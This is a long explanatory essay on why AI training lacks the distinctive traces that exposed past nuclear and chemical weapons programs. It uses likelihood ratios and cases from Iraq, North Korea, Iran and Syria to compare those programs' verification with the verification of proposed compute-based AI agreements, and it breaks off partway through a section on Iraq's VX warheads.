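# Why AI Training Lacks the Telltale Signatures of Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Programs

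## What is a signature, and what must it tell apart?

Arms control verification checks whether states keep the agreements they have signed. States declare what they have, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they count and measure. Inspectors also look for the physical traces that secret weapons programs leave. Civilian work rarely produces some of these traces, such as particles of highly enriched uranium or the breakdown products of a nerve agent, so finding them is strong evidence that the work was not civilian.

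Researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or monitor the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Those agreements would need verification too, but the older method is harder to apply because developers train AI models on the same chips, and in the same kind of building, used for lawful computing. Experiments in 2026 showed that an observer with access to power measurements can often recognize training. But much of the difficulty is that recognizing training does not show that somebody broke a rule.

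### Signatures and odds

A signature is an observable trace that is much more likely if a given activity took place than if it did not. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely, which in arms control means the probability of the evidence if there is a violation, divided by its probability if there is none. If the ratio is 1, even striking evidence does not help show whether there was a violation.

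The ratio alone does not give the chance that a violation occurred. For that one also needs the odds before the evidence came in (the prior odds), where odds are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Doctors use this rule routinely. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) works through an example from eye medicine. About 2.5 percent of people over 40 in southern India have a common form of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. A laser scan gives a suspicious reading for 60 percent of people with the disease and 3 percent of people without it, so the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.03, or 20. The prior odds are 1 to 39. Multiplying them by 20 gives odds of 20 to 39, or a probability of about 34 percent. (Parikh and colleagues round early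 and get 37.5 percent.) Among 1,000 people, the scan flags 15 of the 25 who have the disease and about 29 of the 975 who don't, so roughly two out of three flagged patients do not have the disease.

Even a high likelihood ratio may not be conclusive when a disease is rare. Parikh and colleagues describe a ratio above 10 as a large and often conclusive increase in the likelihood of disease, but in their own example, glaucoma is still less likely than not after a suspicious scan with a ratio of 20.

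A signature can be strong only if innocent activity almost never produces it, because a likelihood ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. Suppose the scanner caught every case of glaucoma but still wrongly flagged 3 percent of healthy people. The ratio would rise to 33, the highest possible at that false-alarm rate, and the patient's probability of having glaucoma would rise to 46 percent. If the scanner still missed four cases in ten but flagged only one healthy person in a thousand, the ratio would be 600 and the probability about 94 percent.

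Weaker pieces of evidence can add up because their ratios multiply. In the glaucoma case, high eye pressure (ratio 6.25), a damaged-looking optic disc (20) and the scan (20) together raise the patient's probability of having the disease from 2.5 percent to more than 98 percent. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the tests' errors are independent, so two meters on the same power cable count as little more than one piece of evidence.

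Clean results are also evidence, though often weaker than people suppose. A normal scan has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.97, or about 0.41, so it lowers the probability of glaucoma from 2.5 percent to about 1 percent.

The medical analogy fails in an important respect, because a state that breaks an agreement will try to suppress the traces or make lawful work look the same. There is also no large sample of known treaty violators from which to estimate the rates. Even in medicine, Parikh and colleagues warn, the most decisive ratios have wide margins of error because data at the extremes are scarce. Numbers for arms control are mostly rough judgments, and the rule is useful there chiefly as a way to reason clearly.

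### Training, chips and thresholds

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The computer runs the model on data, measures how far the output falls short of the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers without changing the weights. The two can overlap. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, the model first generates large numbers of answers, and the developer's software then adjusts the weights according to how well those answers scored.

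An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. The same chip can train a model one day and serve customers the next without modification. Operators install thousands of these chips in data centers, buildings that supply them with electricity and remove their heat. Analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts of power, and cites the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide.

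Most proposed agreements would regulate AI through this hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give three reasons: AI development requires chips, few companies can make them, and the size of a training run is a rough proxy for the danger of the resulting model. An agreement therefore usually sets a compute threshold, an amount of calculation or chip capacity above which its rules apply.

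As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, negotiators can write such a threshold as a limit on processing speed, in operations per second, or on the total number of operations in a run. An inspector can check a speed limit by counting chips, but checking a total requires reconstructing the run's history, which a single inspection can't do. For example, a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training, and a real run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in 29 days and 10,000 chips in about 290. An inspector who visits partway through can't tell from the machines whether a run will stop just short of the threshold or cross it.

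The total does not have to build up in one place either. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and that a state evading a ban would have good reason to try.

### A reference agreement

The problem is easier to analyze with a specific agreement in mind. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay in the security journal War on the Rocks, describes one between the United States and China. Each state may conduct an AI training run above a specified amount of computation on covered chips only if it declares the run in advance and the run is monitored.

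In Daley's outline, national law in both countries would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A jointly controlled secretariat would receive a narrow selection of those records, compare them with chip inventories, and request access to a site when something did not match. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

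Under this agreement, both countries may train models as large as they like, but each gets warning of what the other is doing. Daley does not specify the threshold or the list of chips, and assumes that both governments want to avoid surprise badly enough to accept monitoring. A government that expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to sign. A real version would also need the cooperation of other countries with chips and cloud services. The obstacle that most concerns Daley is that monitoring would expose secrets.

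No such agreement is in force as of December 5, 2026. However, after a September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The plan for the dialogue was to share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Daley's declaration would have to arrive before the run began, whereas an incident alert goes out after something has gone wrong.

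Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's report on his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions neither a limit on training nor a duty to declare it. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how even the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

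### Three questions

Suppose Daley's agreement were in force, and an American analyst noticed a large new building in China with rows of cooling equipment on the roof. The analyst would want to know whether it is a factory or a data center full of covered chips. If it is a data center, the machines might be training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. If they are training a model, the analyst would also want to know whether that breaks the agreement.

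Evidence can be excellent for one of these questions and useless for the next, because a likelihood ratio compares two specific possibilities. Heavy cooling is common at data centers and rare at warehouses, so it has a high ratio for "data center" against "warehouse". Its ratio is about 1 for "data center that breaks the agreement" against "data center that keeps it", since both need cooling. This difference is easy to miss in the field's vocabulary. Koopmanschap and Barten use the "distinguishing signatures" of hidden facilities to mean distinctive buildings and large power consumption, which are signatures of a data center but not of training, let alone forbidden training.

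Other researchers divide the work along similar lines. Scher and Thiergart separate finding the chips from checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish declared uses of computing power, where the inspector has to check that the declaration is true, from undeclared uses, where the inspector has to establish that there are none. They also caution that proof that a developer stayed below a limit on operations does not show that the limit was well chosen.

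Under Daley's agreement, a declared training run and an undeclared one can use the same chips, code and electricity. The difference is a filing with the secretariat, so measurements of the machines can't reveal it without the register to compare against. Good evidence of a very large training run would almost prove a violation at a site with no declaration, but it would do little to show one at a site where a declared run was already under way.

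The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 offer a contrast. A comprehensive ban would have outlawed every nuclear explosion, so proof of an explosion would also have been proof of a violation. But seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and governments wanted inspections to resolve the doubtful cases. Daley recalls that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The two sides did not agree on a number, which was not their only disagreement, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

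### How long a trace lasts and how far it carries

The seismic case also shows that a trace's value depends not only on its likelihood ratio but on how far it travels and how long it lasts. Shock waves from an underground explosion travel through the earth to instruments in other countries, and the testing state cannot contain them. They pass quickly, but a seismograph that is already running records them permanently. They travel very far, but they were ambiguous evidence of a test. Enriched uranium has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Analysts can learn a great deal from its isotopic make-up about how it was produced, and particles can cling to surfaces for years, but somebody has to enter the building and wipe those surfaces to collect them.

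A signature's persistence determines how long inspectors can be delayed without losing the evidence. If a trace lasts for years, a state gains little by stalling them for a month. But the electricity that a training run draws is useful only to someone measuring it during the run. The run leaves behind mostly data, namely the finished weights and whatever logs the operator kept, which the operator can move or erase. This is why Daley's agreement relies so heavily on tamper-evident records. These legally required records would have to provide the kind of lasting evidence that uranium dust provides by accident.

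## How did nuclear programs give themselves away?

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a state has to manufacture either one. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that best sustains a chain reaction. Reprocessing dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium that formed in it. Both involve handling material as gas, powder or liquid, and a little always escapes.

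The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear programs, looks for traces of material that have escaped from nuclear processes. Its inspectors wipe walls, ducts and tools with cotton cloths 10 centimeters square, a method called environmental sampling. *Environmental sample analysis*, a guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the working assumption that every process releases small amounts of material, however tightly the operators seal it.

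### What a speck of uranium records

A uranium particle one micrometer across weighs about five trillionths of a gram. Its radioactivity is too faint to detect, but it contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms. That is enough for a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, to measure the proportions of the isotopes.

About 0.7 percent of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, with little variation around the world. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. Fire, acid and burial do not alter the proportion, because uranium isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Raising it takes an enrichment plant. A particle at 60 percent is therefore extremely strong evidence that somebody enriched the uranium. It can be much weaker evidence that the enrichment happened where the particle was found, and much of the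 long argument over Iran was about whether uranium found there had been enriched there.

Laboratories examine a swipe in two ways. Bulk analysis dissolves everything on the cloth and gives the average composition. Particle analysis measures specks one at a time. Suppose a swipe picks up 1,000 particles of natural uranium and one particle of the same size enriched to 90 percent. The average is 0.8 percent, which a trace of ordinary reactor fuel could also produce, but particle analysis can find the highly enriched particle. According to the IAEA, particle analysis can also indicate whether the material has been in a reactor, what production process it went through and how old it is. Bulk analysis is more sensitive for very small total amounts.

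The method is so sensitive that a speck carried in on an inspector's sleeve could falsely implicate a plant. The IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin* describes the precautions. Inspectors work in pairs, one handling the swipes and the other the equipment. Staff then relabel the samples so that the analysts don't know where they came from, and at least two laboratories measure them in detail. The agency analyzes more than 400 samples in an average year.

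### Dating plutonium

Analysts can also work out when a plant separated its plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so fresh plutonium starts with almost none, and the americium then builds up at a known rate. After *t* years the ratio between the two is close to

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2<sup>t/14.3</sup> − 1

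Plutonium separated in the spring of 1990 would contain about 11.5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241 by the summer of 1992. The figure would be 17 if the plant had separated it a year earlier, and 6 if a year later. An IAEA account of its laboratory methods specifically mentions this measurement for samples from glove boxes and hot cells, the sealed enclosures in which workers handle plutonium. The resulting date can be wrong, because incomplete removal of the americium makes a sample look too old, and a blend of old and new plutonium gives a date in between.

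The other plutonium isotopes show how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Plutonium-239 forms first, and some of it absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 grows with exposure. An operator's false history of the fuel therefore has to match both the date and the isotopic mixture.

### Counting the material

Environmental sampling reveals the kind of material present, but it says little about the amount. For that, inspectors rely on fissile material accounting, in which they compare an operator's books with what they weigh and measure themselves. (Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction.) Over any period,

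material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA judges the result against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that one bomb could be made. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, enough to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*. At 60 percent, that stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. The agency should detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, according to an IAEA report on Iran (2025).

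Nuclear material accounting is imprecise at large plants. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounting also covers only what the state has declared, and an inventory of AI chips would have the same limit.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq built most of its weapons program without declaring it to the IAEA, but it looked cooperative if judged only on the material it had declared. Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the declared nuclear fuel and found it in place. After the war, the first inspection team soon located most of the safeguarded material, according to an article in the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Iraqi staff had moved irradiated highly enriched fuel out of the Tuwaitha research center at the height of the bombing and buried it in farmland, and they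 readily showed the inspectors where.

In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992), the latter of whom had led one of the inspection teams, estimated that Iraq's program had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and had cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion over a decade. A map that Physics Today (1992) printed with their article shows experimental work at Tuwaitha, industrial enrichment at Tarmiya, a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat and bomb design at Al Atheer.

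Iraq had concentrated on calutrons, which most outsiders considered obsolete. A calutron, or electromagnetic separator, turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends the beam with a large magnet. The lighter uranium-235 curves more tightly and lands in its own collector. The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then moved on to cheaper methods. Iraq was also pursuing centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium gas by weight, and most experts thought it was pursuing only those, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*.

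In a calutron, much of the uranium misses the collectors and coats the inside of the vacuum tank, and workers have to wash it out. Iraq had held Western hostages near some of its nuclear sites and released them in December 1990. An American official told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that particles recovered from the hostages may have given the United States its first hint of Iraq's calutrons. This account rests on one unnamed official, and a defector and the inspections imposed by the ceasefire probably did more to expose the program. But the Joint Research Centre notes that samples the IAEA later took near the bombed plants confirmed that uranium had escaped from them. Environmental sampling became a standard part of inspections in the following years.

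Routine inspections missed Iraq's program even though the trace had existed for years, because nobody was taking samples where the work was going on. Even at Tuwaitha, which was under inspection, Iraq secretly produced a minute amount of plutonium at a reactor, according to the Wisconsin Project.

It is harder to establish how close Iraq came to a bomb. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material, but that estimate depended on how well an unfinished industrial plant would have run, which swipe samples could not test. Evidence of the program's purpose came instead from plans that inspectors found for an implosion device, which squeezes a bomb's core until it explodes.

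### North Korea, 1992

North Korea gave inspectors a much more exact account to test. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, an eightieth of a significant quantity, from damaged fuel rods taken from its small reactor at Yongbyon. It said it had done this in a single reprocessing campaign in the spring of 1990, at a plant it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Extracting a little plutonium from broken rods is a plausible experiment for a country learning to handle nuclear fuel.

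By July, the IAEA's measurements had begun to diverge from North Korea's declaration. The agency's account describes two discrepancies. The plutonium that North Korea presented did not have the isotopic composition that the declared fuel would have produced, and it did not match the plutonium left in the waste. When a plant dissolves a batch of fuel, a little plutonium stays in the waste solution, and it should have the same composition as the plutonium recovered. The agency's analyses pointed to several reprocessing campaigns, but North Korea had declared only one.

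Here a signature exposed a specific lie. North Korea could have cleaned the building or refused entry to a room, but once it had handed over product and waste and described the fuel they came from, the two materials had to match each other and the description. Its officials probably underestimated how much a laboratory could learn from such small samples.

The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration, because an isotope ratio is the same for a gram as for a kilogram. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) reports that the IAEA could not tell whether the discrepancy was in grams or kilograms, so it could have been a bookkeeping matter or enough plutonium for a bomb. The article combined intelligence with the inspectors' findings to put the possible amount at 6 to 13 kilograms, a range that runs from less than one significant quantity to more than one and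 a half.

Waste from reprocessing could have narrowed the range, because its volume and content depend on how much fuel went through the plant. The IAEA asked to visit two sites that appeared to hold such waste, and North Korea refused. According to the IAEA's history of the dispute, the Director General then invoked a rarely used power, the special inspection, to demand access beyond the declared sites. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspection. Its declaration had been discredited, but it had kept secret how much plutonium it had separated.

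### Iran and the imported parts

In early 2003, Iran acknowledged that it had made centrifuge components at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, supposedly a workshop. It maintained that nobody had used nuclear material there and that all testing had been by computer simulation. According to the IAEA's June 2003 report, Iran did not have to declare a factory for centrifuge parts, but the agency asked to take samples anyway.

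Before the IAEA took samples from the building in August, it had undergone "considerable modifications" that might affect the accuracy of the sampling, according to an IAEA Board resolution (2003). The samples still contained particles of both high enriched and low enriched uranium, the IAEA reported later that year. Inspectors had already found two types of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site.

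Those particles disproved the claim that Kalaye had never held nuclear material, and Iran soon admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas. They did not settle whether Iran had also made highly enriched uranium. Iran attributed them to contamination from centrifuge components it had bought abroad, and said it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 percent with centrifuges. A later IAEA report includes both this explanation and the agency's objection that the particles were unlike anything in Iran's declared stock.

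The objection was correct, but it did little to decide between the two explanations. Second-hand machines from a foreign weapons program and a secret Iranian plant would both leave traces of uranium that was missing from the declared stock. Taken alone, the swipe samples from Iran were probably about equally likely under either explanation.

In 2005 Pakistan handed over centrifuge equipment that inspectors could compare with the particles found in Iran. If the contamination story was true, the dust from both should match, whereas a match would be a coincidence if Iran had enriched the uranium itself. The highly enriched particles matched. The Associated Press' *UN Agency Findings Support Iranian Claims on Uranium* (2005) quotes a senior Western diplomat confirming that the traces came from imported equipment. Lewis, in *IAEA Clears Iran on HEU*, says that without the Pakistani equipment the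 head of the IAEA had been able to call Iran's account only plausible.

The level of enrichment helped identify the manufacturers. Inspectors traced particles at 54 percent to Pakistan's weapons program, according to Radio Farda. They attributed others at 36 percent to Russian equipment that Pakistan may have bought used and then sold on. An American analyst quoted in its report said only Russia made that type of uranium.

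Iran's claim therefore held up for the highly enriched traces, the part that mattered most to accusers who had treated those traces as evidence of a bomb program. Nuclear Engineering International reported at the time that results for the low enriched particles were less clear-cut. Two years later the IAEA still could not draw conclusions about the original nature of parts of the program, partly because enrichment technology has both civilian and military uses. To blame used foreign parts, Iran also had to admit that it had bought them.

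Iran fared worse in the later case of Turquzabad, a warehouse district near Tehran. Israel had publicly identified a building there as a secret nuclear store, and Iran said it was a carpet-cleaning business. Inspectors took samples in 2019 and found particles of chemically processed uranium. They found such particles at three of the four undeclared locations they were investigating, according to an IAEA report (2022). At the fourth, Iran had cleared and leveled the ground so thoroughly in 2003 and 2004 that the agency saw no point in sampling it.

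The agency was willing to accept an explanation here too. In 2023 Iran offered a possible source for the depleted uranium (uranium with less than the natural share of uranium-235) at one of the sites, Marivan. The IAEA (2024) closed that question, although it still held that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear work there. It received no explanation it considered credible for Turquzabad or a site called Varamin. In a written reply to the agency in 2025, Iran attributed the contamination to sabotage or some other malicious act.

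The sabotage story is much harder to test than the story about imported parts. If the centrifuges arrived contaminated, particular equipment in another country would have matching dust on it, which someone could check. A saboteur could have brought any kind of uranium from anywhere, so hardly any further sample could count against the claim. The claim could still be true, but it rests on Iran's word. In June 2025, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi complained that Iran had repeatedly failed to give technically credible answers (Shehadi, 2025, *Iran operated three secret nuclear sites until early 2000s, UN watchdog says*).

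### Syria and the bombed building

In September 2007 Israel bombed a large box-shaped building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert near the Euphrates. American officials later alleged that it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help to make plutonium. Syria called it a military installation, later adding that the work there had involved missiles, and argued that the area lacked the electricity, skilled people and treated water needed for a reactor.

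By late October 2007 Syria had bulldozed the site. IAEA inspectors visited for a single day, on 23 June 2008. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) reports that their swipe samples contained a significant number of chemically processed natural uranium particles. Natural uranium is weaker evidence than the enriched particles found in Iran, since any country that mines or refines uranium has some. But the alleged reactor was of a type that runs on natural uranium, so inspectors would expect to find natural rather than enriched particles there.

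Syria said that one sample had contained three particles while four others from within 30 meters had none, and that any uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles. The first argument is weak, because nobody had alleged that the reactor was running or even loaded with fuel, and an unfinished reactor would leave few particles. The missile explanation deserved a proper test, because some munitions do contain uranium, usually depleted uranium, which is dense and cheap.

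The agency's next report under the same title (2009) put a "low probability" on the uranium having come from missiles, because the particles' isotopes, chemical composition and shape did not match uranium munitions. The particles also differed from anything in Syria's declared stock. When asked about its weapons, Israel replied only that it could not have been the source.

Over the next two years, the case came to depend as much on the site's water pumps as on the particles. The IAEA's 2011 assessment found that the pumps on the river could cool a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria said that they supplied a water treatment plant 5 kilometers away, but no pipe connected the two until Syria laid one after the bombing. The swipes had also picked up graphite and stainless steel, which such a reactor would need, but the graphite particles were too small for a purity test and the steel had other uses.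 The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. According to a footnote, absolute proof of compliance or violation is impossible, and inspectors have to draw reasonable inferences.

The same 2011 report describes a less famous case, in which sampling helped settle a question in Syria's favor. Inspectors had found unexplained uranium particles at a small research reactor that Syria had declared. Syria first blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but samples did not support either explanation. It then said its scientists had done unreported experiments with uranium from a phosphate plant at Homs. In April 2011 inspectors took samples at Homs, found nothing that contradicted this account, and returned the matter to routine monitoring.

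Nothing comparable happened at Dair Alzour while Bashar al-Assad was in power. Satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at three related locations shortly after the IAEA asked to see them in 2008. When inspectors finally took samples at three locations in 2024, traces remained despite the clean-up. Grossi (2025) reported in his September *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that one of them had many particles of processed natural uranium. Some were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making reactor fuel.

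The decisive evidence came from Syria's new government, which took power after Assad fell in late 2024. On 17 July 2026 it wrote to the IAEA about a hidden store and invited inspectors in. The inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the material, Grossi said in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, about what a reactor of the alleged type needs for its first load. At Dair Alzour itself, excavators uncovered cooling structures consistent with those of a reactor, according to *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (Associated Press, 2026).

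On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board declared that Syria was no longer in breach of its obligations. Press accounts differ on how far the agency's wording has changed. According to Murphy's report of 1 September, the agency confirmed that there was a reactor, whereas *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) still uses "very likely". The 55 tonnes of fuel rods in storage leave little doubt. Yet resolving the case took 19 years from the bombing, and it depended on a government willing to give inspectors access, which no improvement in laboratory technique could have replaced.

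### What isotopes leave open

Even the best sample cannot show what a government intended. Grossi described the Syrian reactor as very efficient at producing material for weapons, but said in the same remarks that "intentions cannot be judged". Iran made a related legal argument in its 2025 reply, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit enrichment to 60 percent, and the treaty indeed sets no ceiling. Inspectors can show that a plant made 60 percent uranium, which has few civilian uses, but other states have to judge what it was for. In Iraq, weapon designs showed the purpose, but such documents are easier to hide than the dust that inspectors sample.

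It is easier to prove that a state broke the rules than to prove what it intended, because the rules require states to declare their nuclear material. A particle of processed uranium that a state's declarations don't account for is evidence that it failed to declare something, whatever its motive. Nuclear signatures are useful in large part because the traces last and states must report the material that leaves them.

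All of this depends on somebody taking the sample. The IAEA has no inspectors in North Korea today, so it has to watch from a distance. In his 2025 statement, Grossi inferred that the Radiochemical Laboratory was probably reprocessing fuel again, partly because the steam plant serving it had been running almost continuously. Steam shows that the building is in use, but the agency can't determine isotopes, dates or quantities from it.

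Iran is now the more urgent example. The agency has had no access to the country's main nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025, and another war that began on 28 February 2026 brought more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors have never been inside a new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in 2025. They do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to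 let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

The delay harms the agency's uranium accounts much more than the physical evidence. If Iran has enriched uranium at Isfahan, particles will probably still be there when inspectors arrive, as they were at Kalaye after the renovation and in Syria after the site was bulldozed. But the agency aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, and by late November 2026 it had gone 17 months without checking a stock large enough for about ten bombs. Swipes from the old storage rooms could confirm that the uranium was once there, but not where Iran had taken it.

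## What traces did chemical programs leave, and when did the traces mislead?

Chemical weapons programs leave residues too, but these are usually less durable than enriched uranium, because nerve agents start to break down on contact with water. Inspectors therefore often have to infer which agent was present from its breakdown products. They also look for the ingredients, many of which have ordinary industrial uses.

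### Precursors and degradation products

A precursor is an ingredient from which chemists make an agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts toxic chemicals and precursors into three schedules, or lists, by how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin, VX and mustard gas, and a few precursors with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War, but manufacturers now use it to make plastics, so its presence at a plastics factory is not evidence of a weapons program.

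The schedules determine what states must routinely declare, but the ban covers any toxic chemical that a state holds for use as a weapon. Chlorine is on no schedule, and cities disinfect drinking water with it, so laboratory analysis of the gas can't show whether it is meant for a weapon. Yet in 2020 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, told Syria to declare any chlorine that it kept for forbidden purposes, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

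Chemical agents leave degradation products when they react with water, air or soil. Sarin first becomes isopropyl methylphosphonic acid (iPMPA) and then, much more slowly, methylphosphonic acid. iPMPA identifies sarin in particular, but methylphosphonic acid identifies only the family of nerve agents that break down into it. Mustard gas leaves thiodiglycol, which is weaker evidence because makers of inks and dyes also use it. In general, the more of the agent's structure a degradation product keeps, the fewer other substances could have left it.

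### Birjinni

On 25 August 1988, villagers at Birjinni in Iraqi Kurdistan saw Iraqi aircraft drop three clusters of four bombs. They remembered a smell like rotten garlic, and then people struggled to breathe and their skin blistered. At least four died. The Iraqi government denied carrying out such attacks.

In June 1992 a team from Physicians for Human Rights and Human Rights Watch took three soil samples from each of four bomb craters near the village. Chemists at Porton Down, the British government's chemical defense laboratory, analyzed them the following year, and Robin Black and colleagues published the work in 1994. Human Rights Watch's *Scientific First* (1993) reports that all six samples from two of the craters contained mustard gas, thiodiglycol or both. All six from the other two contained methylphosphonic acid and iPMPA, which the organization calls a "unique fingerprint" of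 sarin. The amounts were tiny, with iPMPA at 6 to 200 parts per billion, according to Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*. Porton Down's chief executive told a member of Parliament, in a letter printed in Hansard (1995), that one sample still contained a trace of sarin itself.

The samples left Iraq in a team member's luggage, and couriers carried them to Oklahoma, Boston and Leeds before they reached Porton Down. Almost eight months passed between the digging and the analysis, and the people who held the samples worked with organizations that had already accused Iraq. But Human Rights Watch published the date of every handover and stated that nobody had unpacked the samples on the way. Contamination is also an unlikely explanation for the results, because it would hardly have put mustard in the samples from one pair of craters and sarin in those from the other. The samples from the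 mustard craters also contained tetryl, an explosive common in chemical munitions.

Other soil from the region was clean. *Long term hazards of chemical weapon agents* reports that in August and September 1992, researchers collected ten samples from farmland where people had reported chemical attacks in 1987 and 1988, and six from places with no such history. Porton Down analyzed these too. New Scientist's *Nature breaks up Iraqi toxic trail* (1993) reported no traces of mustard gas or nerve agents in the attacked areas. Based on these few samples, attacked land was about as likely as other land to yield a clean sample (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

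The difference was probably where the teams dug. Porton Down's chemists cautioned that traces last this long only where contamination was heavy, as in a bomb crater. Finding no traces in a plowed field four years later is therefore almost no evidence that the field wasn't attacked.

### Iraq's pesticide company

Iraq began large-scale production of chemical weapons in 1981, soon after its war with Iran started. It could not yet make the equipment or many of the ingredients, so it relied on foreign suppliers, who needed an innocent reason to sell. The program therefore operated as the State Establishment for Pesticide Production.

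The United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) explains why this was convincing. Pesticides of that period required much the same technology, equipment and raw materials as chemical agents, and Iraq's farms did need pesticides. An order for processing equipment was therefore about as likely to come from an honest pesticide company as from a dishonest one. Iraq later declared that it had made about 3,850 tons of chemical agents between 1981 and 1991 and filled some 130,000 munitions.

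The pesticide cover story worked on people who saw only the orders. It would have been much weaker against anyone who could take soil samples from the production site, because making pesticides does not leave residues of mustard gas or sarin. But UN inspectors reached the site only after the 1991 Gulf War, and by then the program was well known because Iraq had used more than 101,000 chemical munitions in combat. An operator secretly training an AI model could similarly claim to be doing ordinary computing, and the training would not leave a distinctive residue.

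### The VX warheads

Iraq first told inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) that it had done only laboratory research on VX, a nerve agent more persistent than sarin. After the inspectors found evidence that it had done more, Iraq admitted in 1996 that it had produced 3.9 tons, but said it had destroyed all of it in 1991 and had never put any into a warhead.

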